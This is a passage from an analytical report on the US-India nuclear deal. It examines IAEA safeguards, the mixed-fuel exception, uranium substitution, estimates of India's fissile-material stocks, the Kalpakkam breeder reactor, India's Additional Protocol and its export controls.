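The IAEA can conclude much more about some other states. It reached its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material was in peaceful use, for 75 states with comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol, according to a table by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA. In those states it had found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

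The IAEA can't reach that conclusion about India, which openly makes plutonium for weapons at sites that inspectors don't visit. Its finding also doesn't cover whether inspected sites support the uninspected ones. If India burned imported uranium in a listed reactor and saved its own uranium for weapons, every listed item would still be in peaceful use and the IAEA's finding would be correct.

### Three streams instead of two

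The plan's name suggests two groups of sites, one civilian and inspected, the other military and closed. In April 2016 Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, argued that it had in fact produced three:

- **Civilian safeguarded:** sites that India calls civilian and opens to the IAEA.
- **Civilian unsafeguarded:** sites that do civilian work, such as generating electricity, but stay closed to inspectors.
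- **Military:** sites that serve the weapons program.

The unsafeguarded civilian sites cause the most difficulty. A power reactor closed to inspectors may only make electricity, but outsiders can't confirm this, and India may lawfully use the reactor's plutonium in weapons. Ahmed, who had taught at a university in Islamabad, argued that Pakistan has to plan for everything India could make at such sites, as well as the plutonium India has already set aside for weapons.

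Robertson and Carlson also found that the civilian and military streams overlap. Some civilian sites may add to India's unsafeguarded stock of weapons-usable material even while operating under the IAEA agreement. *India's Nuclear Safeguards* (Carlson 2018) calls the result an unverified "grey zone" between military and civilian material.

### How imported uranium could help make bomb plutonium

Kalman Robertson, then at the Australian National University, described one such route to an Australian parliamentary committee examining a new agreement to sell uranium to India. Hibbs (2015) reports the case as hypothetical in *India's Bilateral Obligations*. The case matches two provisions of the IAEA agreement, one on temporary safeguards and the other on reactors that burn a mixture of safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel.

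Suppose India loads natural uranium into a power reactor that is normally outside safeguards. A quarter of the uranium is Australian and the rest is Indian. The reactor comes under temporary safeguards because the Australian uranium is safeguarded. India notifies the IAEA, and inspectors make arrangements.

India runs the reactor briefly and removes the fuel early, while the plutonium in it is still weapons-grade. Suppose the whole load contains 40 kilograms of plutonium. Ordinarily, all plutonium made with the help of safeguarded uranium would come under safeguards. But under paragraph 25 of the agreement, if safeguarded material supplies less than 30 percent of the fissile isotopes in the reactor, safeguards apply only to the matching share of the plutonium.

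The Australian share here is 25 percent, so 10 kilograms stay under safeguards and 30 kilograms do not. India can take the 30 kilograms to a closed reprocessing plant and use them in weapons, enough for three bombs at the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms each. The temporary safeguards on the reactor also end once the safeguarded material has left it.

India chooses the mixture, and a small change across the threshold makes a large difference. If 31 percent of the uranium were Australian, the exception would not apply and all 40 kilograms would stay under safeguards. At 29 percent, about 28 kilograms would be exempt.

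On paper, the unsafeguarded plutonium comes from India's own uranium, not Australia's. But the Australian uranium helps India run the reactor, since India would need a third more of its own uranium to fill it without imports. Robertson told the committee that Australian uranium could "indirectly benefit" India's weapons program, and that allowing this was a lower standard than Australia had set in its agreements with Russia and China.

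Substitution would be harder than using the mixed-fuel exception, because India needs the IAEA's agreement for each swap and has to provide comparable material in return. The exception applies automatically once the fuel is mixed in the required proportions.

Outsiders would probably not find out if India used the exemption. IAEA inspectors would know that safeguarded uranium had gone into the reactor, but the agreement generally forbids the agency to publish what it learns in India. The IAEA's annual conclusion would not change, because exempt plutonium is no longer under safeguards and so would not count as diverted.

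### Suppliers that want to track their own uranium

Some suppliers have tried to learn more through their own agreements. Australia, Canada and the United States normally require a buyer to account separately for the nuclear material they supply. The IAEA does not distinguish material by country of origin.

India refused to provide the tracking information, arguing that IAEA safeguards were sufficient. Hibbs wrote in February 2015 that India's Department of Atomic Energy already collected the necessary data for its own security purposes. Canada and the United States had to track their material partly by indirect means. Hibbs suggested this might be because those governments had allowed India to use their material in facilities that also served its weapons program.

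American officials seemed to find a way around the problem in 2015. As Carlson described it, the United States would supply only finished fuel assemblies for American-supplied reactors, which would keep its material in a "bubble" within India's fuel cycle. India would provide detailed operating information so Washington could calculate how much plutonium the reactors made. This would work for American fuel in American-supplied reactors, but not for a country such as Australia, which sells uranium for others to turn into fuel.

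### The Indian reply

K. L. Ramakumar, a retired official of India's Department of Atomic Energy, has answered the critics in a personal capacity in his conference presentation *An Overview of Important Features of India's Safeguards Agreement (INFCIRC/754)*. He argues that the disputed paragraphs on temporary safeguards, mixed fuel, substitution and blending are standard. They come from an older IAEA model that is also the basis for the agreements with Pakistan and Israel.

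The IAEA had applied safeguards in India on that model since 1969. Inspected and uninspected work went on side by side, and every year the agency concluded that the safeguarded items had remained in peaceful use. Ramakumar finds it "very intriguing" that the same rules have become a problem. He also notes that the list has grown. When he wrote, more than 76 percent of India's nuclear power generation was under safeguards, and the number of power plants outside them had not risen.

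He is right that India did not invent these rules for the deal. The IAEA told its board in 2008 that it had negotiated the draft using its guidance for agreements of the older type. But the NSG waiver gave India far more access to foreign uranium than it had before, so an exception for mixing imported fuel with Indian fuel could matter much more. The critics are worried about transfers that the agreement permits, so the clean annual conclusions don't settle the question either.

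The two sides also judge India by different standards. Ramakumar uses India's own earlier agreements, while Carlson uses the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, because Singh had promised to match the practices of other leading nuclear countries. Those states' agreements vary, but none allows safeguarded material in an unsafeguarded facility or unsafeguarded material in a safeguarded one.

India does better on some other measures. Carlson acknowledges that India has placed a larger proportion of its facilities under safeguards than China or Russia, though a far smaller one than Britain or the United States. He also acknowledges that India can't reverse a listing. The IAEA inspects every listed site in India. According to JAEA, the IAEA applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across the five nuclear-weapon states in 2024, and those states' agreements let them withdraw material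 from safeguards.

Robertson and Carlson proposed that India give up the options that let it use safeguarded items to make unsafeguarded material, and place the most sensitive parts of its nuclear power industry under continuous safeguards. Continuous safeguards would be a real sacrifice for India because they would apply to plants it has deliberately kept closed to inspectors. India would lose much less by giving up the mixed-fuel exception, and almost nothing if Ramakumar is right that the two kinds of work have never overlapped.

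## India's production of bomb material after the deal

India promised to work with the United States towards a treaty that would end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons everywhere, but it never promised to stop its own production.

### A promise to negotiate

After India's 1998 tests, Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott spent 14 meetings trying to get India to freeze production of bomb material, among other things, Weiss recounts in *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*. Bush's negotiators also began by firmly demanding a cutoff. India refused, and Bush told his negotiators to settle because he did not want to leave New Delhi without an agreement.

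Ending production of fissile material for weapons would have fitted Singh's promise to take on the "same responsibilities and practices" as other leading nuclear countries. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) reports that all five recognized nuclear-weapon states had said they no longer made such material, though China had said so only informally. But in August 2006 Singh told India's parliament that his government was "not willing to accept a moratorium".

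Three members of Congress tried to make American nuclear exports to India depend on limits to its weapons program, but their amendments failed. Representative Howard Berman proposed withholding American fuel until India stopped making fissile material for weapons, and Senator Jeff Bingaman proposed a similar rule for exports of nuclear material. Representative Brad Sherman's weaker amendment would have let India buy fuel each year if the president certified that its weapons program had not increased its use of Indian uranium the year before.

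The Hyde Act instead makes it American policy to "encourage India not to increase" its production of fissile material at unsafeguarded sites until a treaty or multilateral moratorium takes effect. Under this wording, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, American officials are supposed to try, but India has no obligation. When Bush signed the act, he said he would treat its policy statements as advisory.

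The act was a little firmer about the treaty. Before Bush could exempt India from the usual export rules, he had to determine that India was "working actively" with the United States for the treaty's early conclusion. He made that determination on 10 September 2008.

There is still no treaty. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate to negotiate one in 1995, but it decides by consensus and had not agreed on a text by 2025. Pakistan has long blocked the talks because a ban on new production alone would leave India with a larger stock. In 2006, though, Pakistan's ambassador in Washington said his country would gladly join a moratorium if the United States could bring one about. While the talks are stalled, India gives up nothing by keeping its promise, and it could break the promise only by openly turning against the treaty.

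### How imports free Indian uranium

The Hyde Act also requires the president to tell Congress each year whether imported uranium has affected the rate at which India makes nuclear weapons. Critics of the deal expected it to. India may use imported uranium only in safeguarded reactors, but many of those reactors used to run on Indian uranium. Each tonne India imports for them frees a tonne of its own, which it can use, without breaking any promise, in a reactor that isn't open to inspectors.

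Mian and colleagues estimated how much uranium was at stake. In May 2006, India's annual needs and supply looked like this:

| Indian uranium | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Power reactors, running at 80 percent of capacity | 430 |
| CIRUS and Dhruva, the reactors that made weapons plutonium | 35 |
| Enrichment | 10 |
| **Total needed** | **475** |
| **Output of India's mines** | **Under 300** |

India had been covering the gap from old stocks, which the study projected would run out by 2007. An Indian official told the BBC that there was only enough fuel to last until the end of 2006. India's Planning Commission confirmed that the shortage was forcing reactors to run further and further below capacity, according to *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (2007), a report from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

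The heavy-water reactors that India agreed to place or keep under safeguards would need about 300 tonnes of uranium a year. If India bought all of this abroad, it would free about as much of its own uranium as its mines produced. A planned mine in the Nalgonda district would raise the supply for sites outside safeguards to 450–500 tonnes a year.

India would need most of that uranium to fuel the eight power reactors it kept closed to inspectors. By the study's estimate, they would use about 340 tonnes a year just to generate electricity. CIRUS, Dhruva and enrichment would bring the total to about 385 tonnes. India's existing mines could not supply that much even after the deal, but with the new mine India would have some 70 to 120 tonnes a year left over.

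India could use the surplus uranium to make weapon-grade plutonium in a closed power reactor by removing the fuel early. This uses up uranium quickly, because each tonne of fuel gives only about a seventh of its normal energy. Each tonne removed contains about 0.9 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, so the surplus would yield roughly 60 to 105 kilograms a year. The summary of a draft titled *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal* (2006) gives a similar figure of 60 to 100 kilograms, enough for 12 to 25 weapons at four to five kilograms each.

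### The reply that India had enough uranium anyway

Ashley Tellis argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Atoms for War?* (2006) that India did not need imports to build a very large arsenal. He considered a case in which India used a quarter of the core in each of its eight closed power reactors to make weapon-grade plutonium. All of India's reactors would then need about 26,000 to 36,000 tonnes of uranium over their remaining lives, less than half of the 78,000 tonnes he said India had in the ground. The closed power reactors would make more than 12,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough by his count for over 2,000 weapons. India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms a year, which Tellis took as a sign that it did not want the largest arsenal it could build.

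Tellis's estimate of India's reserves is close to that of Mian and colleagues, who put them even higher, at about 96,500 tonnes, but they disagree about whether reserves were the limit. Ore has to be mined before reactors can use it, and new mines faced strong opposition from people worried about their health. Two state governments had yet to approve mining at large deposits. Annual output therefore matters more than Tellis's total for judging what India could do in the next few years.

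Tellis is more convincing about the weapons program's own needs. CIRUS and Dhruva used 35 tonnes of uranium a year, about an eighth of what India mined. A government determined to make bombs could have supplied these reactors first and let its power stations run short. The imports therefore did more to sustain India's electricity supply than its existing weapons program. They also made it easier to expand that program, since India now gave up less electricity for each extra tonne of uranium it used for weapons.

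### What later estimates show

If India had used the deal to expand quickly, its plutonium stock should have grown much faster than before. The table compares estimates from the 2006 study with those in the fissile material appendix to the SIPRI chapter by Kristensen and Korda, and includes SIPRI's latest warhead count. Zia Mian, the lead author of the 2006 study, also co-wrote the appendix. Enrichment capacity is in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort needed to enrich uranium.

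| | 2006 study | SIPRI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for weapons | About 500 kg | 730 kg, give or take 170 |
| Reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards | 11.5 tonnes in spent fuel, at most 9 tonnes of it separated | 11 tonnes separated, give or take 6 |
| Highly enriched uranium | 0.5–0.7 tonnes | 6.1 tonnes, give or take 2.4 |
| Enrichment capacity | About 4,100 SWU a year | 17,000–31,000 SWU a year |
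| Warheads | 40–50 | About 190 |

India's stock of weapons plutonium has grown by only about 12 kilograms a year. An extra 60 to 100 kilograms a year from 2010 to 2024 would have added 900 to 1,500 kilograms, more than the whole stock today. An estimate from partway through the period, by the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), a research group in Washington, also shows little growth. It put the stock at about 550 kilograms at the end of 2014, with a range of 375 to 750.

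The number of warheads has roughly quadrupled, but India could have built many of the new ones from plutonium it already had. In 2006 it had enough for about 100 warheads and had built no more than about 50. Today's 190 warheads would contain 760 to 950 kilograms of plutonium at four to five kilograms each, slightly more than the central estimate of the stock. India therefore seems to have little weapons plutonium to spare and would probably have to produce it faster to build a much larger arsenal.

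India publishes no figures for its weapons material, so outsiders estimate them, largely from the size of its reactors and how much they probably ran. If India removed fuel early from a power reactor closed to inspectors, these estimates might miss it. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks a small part of India's weapons plutonium came from power reactors. There is no public sign of the surge in production that critics feared, but that absence is weaker evidence than an inspection would provide.

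India's stockpile of highly enriched uranium has grown far more than its stockpile of plutonium. Most of the uranium is fuel for nuclear submarines, some of which are built to carry nuclear missiles. SIPRI's appendix assumes that this uranium is only 30–45 percent uranium-235, and counts none of it as available for weapons. But the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that India also had about 150 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium for thermonuclear weapons. According to the 2006 study, 4,000 SWU could produce 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for one bomb. By that measure, India could now produce enough for four to eight bombs a year if it used all its enrichment capacity for this.

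Ahmed argues in South Asian Voices' *Reactors, Reprocessing, Centrifuges* that India is building extra capacity for this purpose. He relies on an Indian official's remarks that existing plants could already fuel the submarines and that India was keeping open the option of using a new plant for military purposes. Those remarks show that India wanted the option, but not that India has used it.

The Hyde Act made it US policy to encourage India "not to increase" its production of any fissile material at unsafeguarded sites, including submarine fuel. India's enrichment has grown at least fourfold, so that policy has failed, even if little of the increase went into bombs.

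India also has more room to substitute imported uranium for its own than it did in 2006. The government told parliament that safeguarded heavy-water reactors would need about 9,000 tonnes of imported uranium from 2025 to 2033, or about 1,000 tonnes a year. *The Canada–India Uranium Deal Explained*, from the newsletter Finshots, puts domestic output at around 600 tonnes a year, twice the 2006 level. If that is right, India mines perhaps 150 to 200 tonnes a year more than its unsafeguarded reactors and enrichment plant normally need. It may well burn this surplus in its civilian reactors, since the country is still short of uranium overall.

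### How the Kalpakkam breeder could upgrade plutonium

India's 11 tonnes of unsafeguarded reactor-grade plutonium came from the spent fuel of power reactors. India reportedly used plutonium below weapon grade in at least one of its 1998 tests, but weapon designers prefer weapon-grade plutonium. A breeder reactor can in effect exchange reactor-grade plutonium for weapon-grade.

India's 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam achieved its first self-sustaining chain reaction on 6 April 2026, about 16 years late. India's Separation Plan keeps it outside safeguards. The reactor's core burns a mixture of plutonium and uranium and is surrounded by a "blanket" of depleted uranium, which is almost entirely uranium-238. Neutrons that escape the core turn some of this uranium into plutonium-239. The blanket receives fewer neutrons than the core, so relatively little of its plutonium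 becomes plutonium-240, the isotope that makes a bomb less reliable.

Glaser and Ramana (2007), in *Weapon-Grade Plutonium Production Potential in the Indian Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor*, first made a rough estimate of the blanket's yield:

1. Running at 75 percent of capacity, the reactor uses up about 366 kilograms of fissile material a year.
2. It makes 1.05 times as much as it uses, or about 385 kilograms.
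3. The core accounts for 198 to 231 kilograms of that, so the blanket makes the other 154 to 187.
4. The blanket uses up about 36 kilograms of its own material, leaving 118 to 151 kilograms.

They then simulated the reactor in detail and got 144 kilograms a year, which they round to 140. The plutonium in the blanket would be 93 to 96 percent plutonium-239, compared with about 65 percent in the core's fresh fuel. At four to five kilograms per weapon, 140 kilograms is enough for 28 to 35 weapons a year. India was making about 30 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year when they wrote, so the breeder could raise India's output roughly fivefold.

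In normal operation, a reprocessing plant would mix plutonium from the core and the blanket and make it into new fuel. To get weapon-grade plutonium, India would have to process the blanket separately. About 92 of the 144 kilograms would be in separate assemblies around the core, which makes them fairly simple to process separately. The other 52 kilograms would be in the ends of the core's fuel rods, and workers would have to cut those ends off first.

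In the simulation, about 1,012 kilograms of plutonium goes into the core each year and about 903 comes out. If the blanket's plutonium went into weapons, India would have to replace the missing 110 kilograms or so from elsewhere, and somewhat more if the replacement was of lower quality. It could use its reactor-grade stock, which is large enough to cover the shortfall for decades. The reactor would in effect take in a hundred or so kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium each year and produce 140 kilograms of weapon-grade.

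These figures assume that the breeder works well, but India's smaller test breeder has not. Ramana reported that by 2013 it had operated for barely 21 percent of the possible time over 26 years. If the new reactor also ran 21 percent of the time, its blanket would yield about 40 kilograms a year, enough for eight to ten weapons.

Plutonium will also take time to build up. On the refueling schedule Glaser and Ramana assumed, a typical blanket assembly stays in the reactor for the equivalent of 1,440 days at full power, or more than five years at 75 percent of capacity. None of this plutonium is in SIPRI's estimates, which predate the reactor's start.

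### Electricity or weapons

India says it built the breeder to generate electricity. Since the 1950s its planners have had a three-stage program, designed for a country with little good uranium but plenty of thorium. In the first stage, heavy-water reactors burn natural uranium and leave plutonium in their spent fuel. In the second, breeders use that plutonium to make more plutonium and eventually to turn thorium into uranium-233, another fissile material. In the third, reactors would run on thorium and uranium-233. The government describes the Kalpakkam reactor as the start of the second stage, according to Outlook Business' *India aims to expand nuclear capacity*.

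The program is much older than the 2005 deal, so India did not invent this explanation to keep the breeder off the civilian list. But the reactor would contribute very little to the plan. In the simulation, it produces only about 35 kilograms more plutonium a year than it consumes, and its core holds about 1,900 kilograms. It would need more than 50 years to produce enough extra plutonium for a second core, so the next breeders would have to run mostly on plutonium from ordinary reactors. Ramana (2009), in *India and Fast Breeder Reactors*, calls the official forecasts of rapid growth "methodologically flawed".

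India may also have more uranium than its planners assumed. *Uranium in India*, from the Indian research institute NIAS, estimates the country's resources at about three times an earlier figure of 60,000 tonnes. That would be enough for about 30,000 megawatts of heavy-water reactors, which is more than three times India's present nuclear capacity but well short of the 100,000 megawatts the government wants by 2047. Plentiful uranium would make breeders less urgent for electricity and strengthen Tellis's argument that India never needed imports for its weapons.

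Pakistan worries that the breeder is less a step towards thorium than "a deliberate expansion" of India's weapons-usable stockpile, according to South Asian Voices (2026). Kakodkar's statement that India needed its breeders for both energy and deterrence gives Pakistan some reason to think so. Even so, no public evidence shows that India has used breeder plutonium in a weapon or decided to do so. The clearest sign would be India processing the blanket separately from the core, but the reprocessing plant at Kalpakkam is also outside safeguards.

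## India's Additional Protocol and export controls

In 2005, India promised to sign an Additional Protocol to its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Most countries report the capacity of their uranium mines under such a protocol, but India's, which came into force in 2014, requires it to report only on its exports. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how much uranium India can mine. India has done more to carry out a second promise, to control those exports.

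### What the model protocol added

Ordinary safeguards let inspectors check only the material and sites a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had built undeclared nuclear facilities. In 1992 it found that North Korea had secretly diverted plutonium at a declared reactor, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*. The agency's board set up a drafting committee in June 1996 and approved a model protocol on 15 May 1997, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

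Under the Model Additional Protocol, states report on much more than nuclear material. One annex lists activities, such as making parts for enrichment plants, that the IAEA wanted to watch because they are "key chokepoints" in the fuel cycle, according to VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022). A second annex lists equipment whose exports and imports states must report.

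Inspectors can then check these reports by visiting places outside the ordinary inspection list, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. They can also take samples to look for traces of nuclear material. A government with a secret plant would therefore have to keep it out of the records of its mines, factories and foreign suppliers.

The board let the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of these measures to adopt. It also allowed for "other States" that were "prepared to accept" some of the measures, according to the IAEA's *Record of the 1230th Meeting* (2009). India used the wording about other states twelve years later. Its own delegate had introduced that wording, according to Varadarajan's *India and the Additional Protocol* (2009).

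### What India accepted

The contents of the Model Additional Protocol described below come mainly from *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*, a 2009 Los Alamos study by Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues. India's terms come from Varadarajan, who had the text, and from Crail's *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol*.

| Subject (article of the model) | Model protocol | India's protocol |
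|---|---|---|
| Exports (2) | Reports on listed equipment and on large shipments of uranium and thorium | Reports on nuclear exports |
| Imports (2) | Reports on large shipments of uranium and thorium; confirmation of equipment imports if the IAEA asks | Nothing |
| Fuel-cycle research (2) | Description and location, including some research without government funding | Nothing |
| Uranium mining (2) | Location, status and yearly capacity of each mine | Nothing |
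| Access to undeclared places (4–8) | Visits at short notice | Nothing |
| Environmental sampling (6 and 9) | At places inspectors visit, and over wider areas if the board approves | Nothing |
| Inspectors and visas (11 and 12) | Simpler appointment of inspectors; multiple-entry visas | Accepted |
| Communications (14) | Free transmission of data, including automatic signals from cameras and sensors | Accepted |

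The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* counts 30 separate reporting duties in the model protocol and only one new duty for India. Crail describes that duty as covering "nuclear-related exports" in general, but the panel mentions only sales to non-nuclear-weapon states of more than 10 tons of uranium or 20 tons of thorium a year. If that is the whole duty, India will rarely have any uranium exports to report, because it is short of uranium and imports it.

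The IAEA learns about India's customers from India's export reports. If India reports a sale that the buyer has not declared, inspectors have a reason to ask the buyer why. But Uribe and colleagues found that similar reports from Russia and China often repeated what the buyers had already declared. India's reports are most useful when the buyer has no protocol of its own or is hiding something.

The communications article gives the agency quicker access to data it was already entitled to collect. The agency's cameras and instruments at India's listed sites can send their data directly, so inspectors don't have to travel there to collect it. Varadarajan expected this to reduce visits over time and save both sides money.

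India added some protections to the protocol for nuclear activities outside its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The protocol must not "hinder or otherwise interfere" with those activities, a phrase that already appeared in the safeguards agreement. If the IAEA asks India to clarify an export report, India has to cooperate only as far as the answer matters for safeguards in a state that has accepted comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA can therefore ask about the country that bought the goods, but not about the Indian plant that made them.

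### Nine years from promise to protocol

Singh's July 2005 promise of an Additional Protocol had no deadline. Before Bush could exempt India from the usual export rules, the Hyde Act required him to determine that India and the IAEA were making "substantial progress toward concluding" a protocol, but not that they had finished one.

US Mission UNVIE's *IAEA/India* (2008), a leaked cable from Vienna, shows how low that bar was. On 14 August 2008 Ambassador Gregory Schulte discussed with Vilmos Cserveny, a senior IAEA official, how India might meet it by early September. Cserveny thought it would be substantial progress if India attended a third meeting on the subject and received a draft from the agency, neither of which required India to agree to any of the text. He said his staff could write the draft within 24 hours.

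In September India sent the IAEA a letter listing the parts of the model it would accept. On 10 September the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that progress had been substantial, according to the State Department's account in the Congressional Research Service report. Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress the same day.

Waiting for the final text of India's Additional Protocol would have put the US-India nuclear deal at risk. Anil Kakodkar, India's atomic energy chief, told the Americans in 2008 that the protocol was a "complex problem" and that politics in Delhi remained very fragile, according to US Mission UNVIE (2008). Bush also had only a few months left in office. But by going ahead without the text, Washington gave up its best chance to influence the protocol's contents.

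The IAEA's board had little influence over the protocol either. Member states received the draft on 26 February 2009 and approved it on 3 March. Switzerland and Ireland welcomed or supported the protocol but complained that they had been given little time to read it. The American ambassador, whose government had wanted the deal, praised India's decision and raised no objection to the terms.

India signed the protocol on 15 May 2009. Within days, an Indian diplomat in Vienna told the Americans that his government had already completed ratification, according to US Mission UNVIE's *India Safeguards* (2009). If he was right, India needed only to notify the IAEA to bring the protocol into force. It did so more than five years later.

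Before American companies could get licenses for nuclear exports to India, the president had to certify that India's safeguards agreement was in force and that its list of civilian sites was broadly consistent with the Separation Plan. President Barack Obama certified both on 3 February 2010. The Additional Protocol was not among these conditions, so India could leave it unfinished without losing any trade.

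Progress toward ratifying India's Additional Protocol stalled in Singh's last years as prime minister and resumed after a new government took office in May 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (2014). The new government announced on 23 June that it would ratify the protocol. Sethi's *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol* notes that the announcement came three days before a Nuclear Suppliers Group meeting at which India's membership was reportedly on the agenda.

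*India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything*, a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, suggests another explanation, that India was scared into acting by a report on a possible new uranium plant near Mysore, which the defense publisher IHS Jane's had released a few days before the announcement. The post gives no evidence beyond the timing, which the suppliers' meeting and the change of government explain at least as well. The government's own explanation, in the Lok Sabha written answer *Ratification of Additional Nuclear Protocol* (2014), was that ratifying would help India get more electricity from nuclear power and show its support for nonproliferation.

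The protocol came into force on 25 July 2014, nine years and a week after the joint statement. The IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014) counted India as the 124th state with an additional protocol.

### Is the protocol nearly empty?

IAEA staff had drafted an Additional Protocol that would cover India's civilian program. An American cable of February 2009, quoted at length by Arms Control Law, reports that the staff who had worked on it felt they had "wasted their time" and thought the Indians had been "trying to get away with as little as possible". Cserveny conceded that some people would call the result a "Mickey Mouse Additional Protocol", but he saw it as a step towards bringing India into the nonproliferation mainstream. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, called it an "empty sham document".

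India's defenders say critics are judging its protocol by the wrong standard. The Model Additional Protocol is meant to help inspectors find secret nuclear work in countries that have promised not to do any. India openly has a weapons program, so searching for signs of one would achieve little. A reader who answered Kelley on the blog made this argument and added that the IAEA board had invited states like India to choose their own measures. She called India's protocol "weak but not a 'sham'". Sethi, an Indian security analyst, argues that a tailored text was unsurprising given India's exceptional position, since the nuclear powers have tailored texts too.

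The five powers' protocols do differ from the model, but each contains more than India's:

- **United States:** It accepted the whole model, with an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance. It can use the exclusion without giving a reason.
- **Britain and France:** They report mainly on work connected with non-nuclear-weapon states, and they allow inspectors some access. Britain also accepts wide-area sampling where this would help detect secret work in such a state.
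- **Russia and China:** They allow no extra access. But when they mine, enrich or reprocess uranium for a non-nuclear-weapon state, they have to report where they do it.

Under its Additional Protocol, India reports its exports but not how or where it made the goods. Varadarajan, who admired the result, called India's protocol "even less onerous" than those of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and credited India's negotiators with reducing the burden to virtually nothing.

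India kept the letter of its promise. Singh had undertaken to sign and adhere to "an" Additional Protocol for civilian facilities, and the IAEA's board approved India's. He set no deadline, so the long delay did not break the promise.

It is much harder to say that India fulfilled the purpose. Nobody had asked for a search for hidden weapons plants, which the defenders rightly say would make no sense in India. India could have reported on its civilian research, imports and mines, and let inspectors visit more of its civilian sites, while keeping its military sites closed. The American protocol shows that a nuclear-armed state can do this. India also accepted less than the least open of the five nuclear powers did, although Singh had promised to match the practices of leading nuclear countries. India's export reports do help the IAEA notice secret programs in other countries, which is one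 purpose of the model protocol.

IAEA officials also feared that Pakistan and Brazil would demand equally weak terms. Pakistan, Brazil and Israel had not begun negotiating a protocol by October 2024, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Egypt refuses to accept one until Israel joins the NPT or agrees to a zone free of nuclear weapons. Washington's acceptance of Israel's program has therefore given Egypt an argument for keeping its own inspections limited.

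### The promise to control exports

When Singh made his promises on exports, India had already done much of the legal work for them. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Act became law in June 2005, about six weeks before the joint statement. The act forbids people to export anything they know is intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles to deliver them. India also has a control list, called SCOMET, of sensitive goods that exporters need permission to sell abroad.

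India had been reluctant to commit to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines because the group sometimes changes them and India has no vote. But according to the Congressional Research Service, India declared its adherence to them in a letter of 8 September 2008, and to the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines in another letter the next day. The group's waiver asks its chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, but the members don't have to take India's advice.

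The Hyde Act requires the United States to cut off nuclear exports to India if it finds that India has broken its promise to follow either set of guidelines, but India's promise about the protocol had no penalty attached.

The law that approved the 123 agreement also required Bush to certify that American policy was to seek tighter limits on trade in enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on such limits in 2011, including one that restricts this trade to NPT members in good standing. That rule excludes India from buying the technology, even though India had promised to follow the group's guidelines in its own exports.

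### How well India enforces its rules

Most of the favorable evidence is about India's laws. In 2008 the State Department judged that India had brought its export controls into line with both sets of guidelines as they stood in 2005, and that it could make later updates. Bush needed that finding to complete the deal, so the department had an interest in reaching it. At the IAEA board in 2009, Kakodkar said India was committed to keeping its controls consistent with "the best international standards".

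There is less public evidence about enforcement, and some of it reflects poorly on India. The news site Scoop published part of a leaked American cable that describes two cases American diplomats raised with an Indian official named Arya. In one, the Indian company Nickunj Eximp had proposed to ship high-density graphite to an Iranian chemical company. Some reactors use graphite, and India's control list limits how much nuclear-grade graphite a company may export. Arya said the case was going through a "legal process, which takes time".

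The other case concerned a small gauge sent to a buyer in Jakarta. Arya thought it might have gone through the mail, "bypassing proper shipment procedures". He asked the Americans why the suppliers' group did not control the gauge if it had military uses. India was investigating, but seems to have known less about the shipment than the Americans did.

In July 2006, a year after the joint statement, the United States also imposed sanctions on two Indian chemical firms over sales to Iran. It acted under an American law on trade with Iran and Syria, so the sanctions don't show that the firms broke Indian rules.

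None of these cases involved the Indian government transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology, the most dangerous thing Singh promised not to do. They suggest that private exporters sometimes evaded the controls or tried to. They can't show how often this happens, because diplomats hear only about the shipments that somebody notices.

### The stalled bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group

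In November 2010 the Obama administration said it would support India's membership in four export-control groups "in a phased manner". India has since joined three of them. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016. In December 2017 it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and in January 2018 it joined the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials. These groups admit members by consensus, so no existing member blocked India's entry.

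The fourth regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has not admitted India. The United States circulated a paper on Indian membership in May 2011, but the group reached no decision that year or the next. The Congressional Research Service thought Washington was pushing less hard than it had for the 2008 waiver. India formally applied in May 2016. The members met in Seoul the following month but could not agree, mainly because China objected to admitting a state that had not signed the NPT. The bid has been stalled since.

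China's vote probably explains better than India's export record why three export control groups have admitted India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has not. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but to none of the other three. Pakistan, which has close ties to China, applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the same month as India, and China has called for common rules for all applicants outside the NPT.

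India does not need to join the group to buy fuel and reactors from its members, because the waiver already allows those sales. Joining would give India a vote on the guidelines it has promised to follow and a veto over Pakistan's application.

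## India's halt to nuclear testing and the American termination clause

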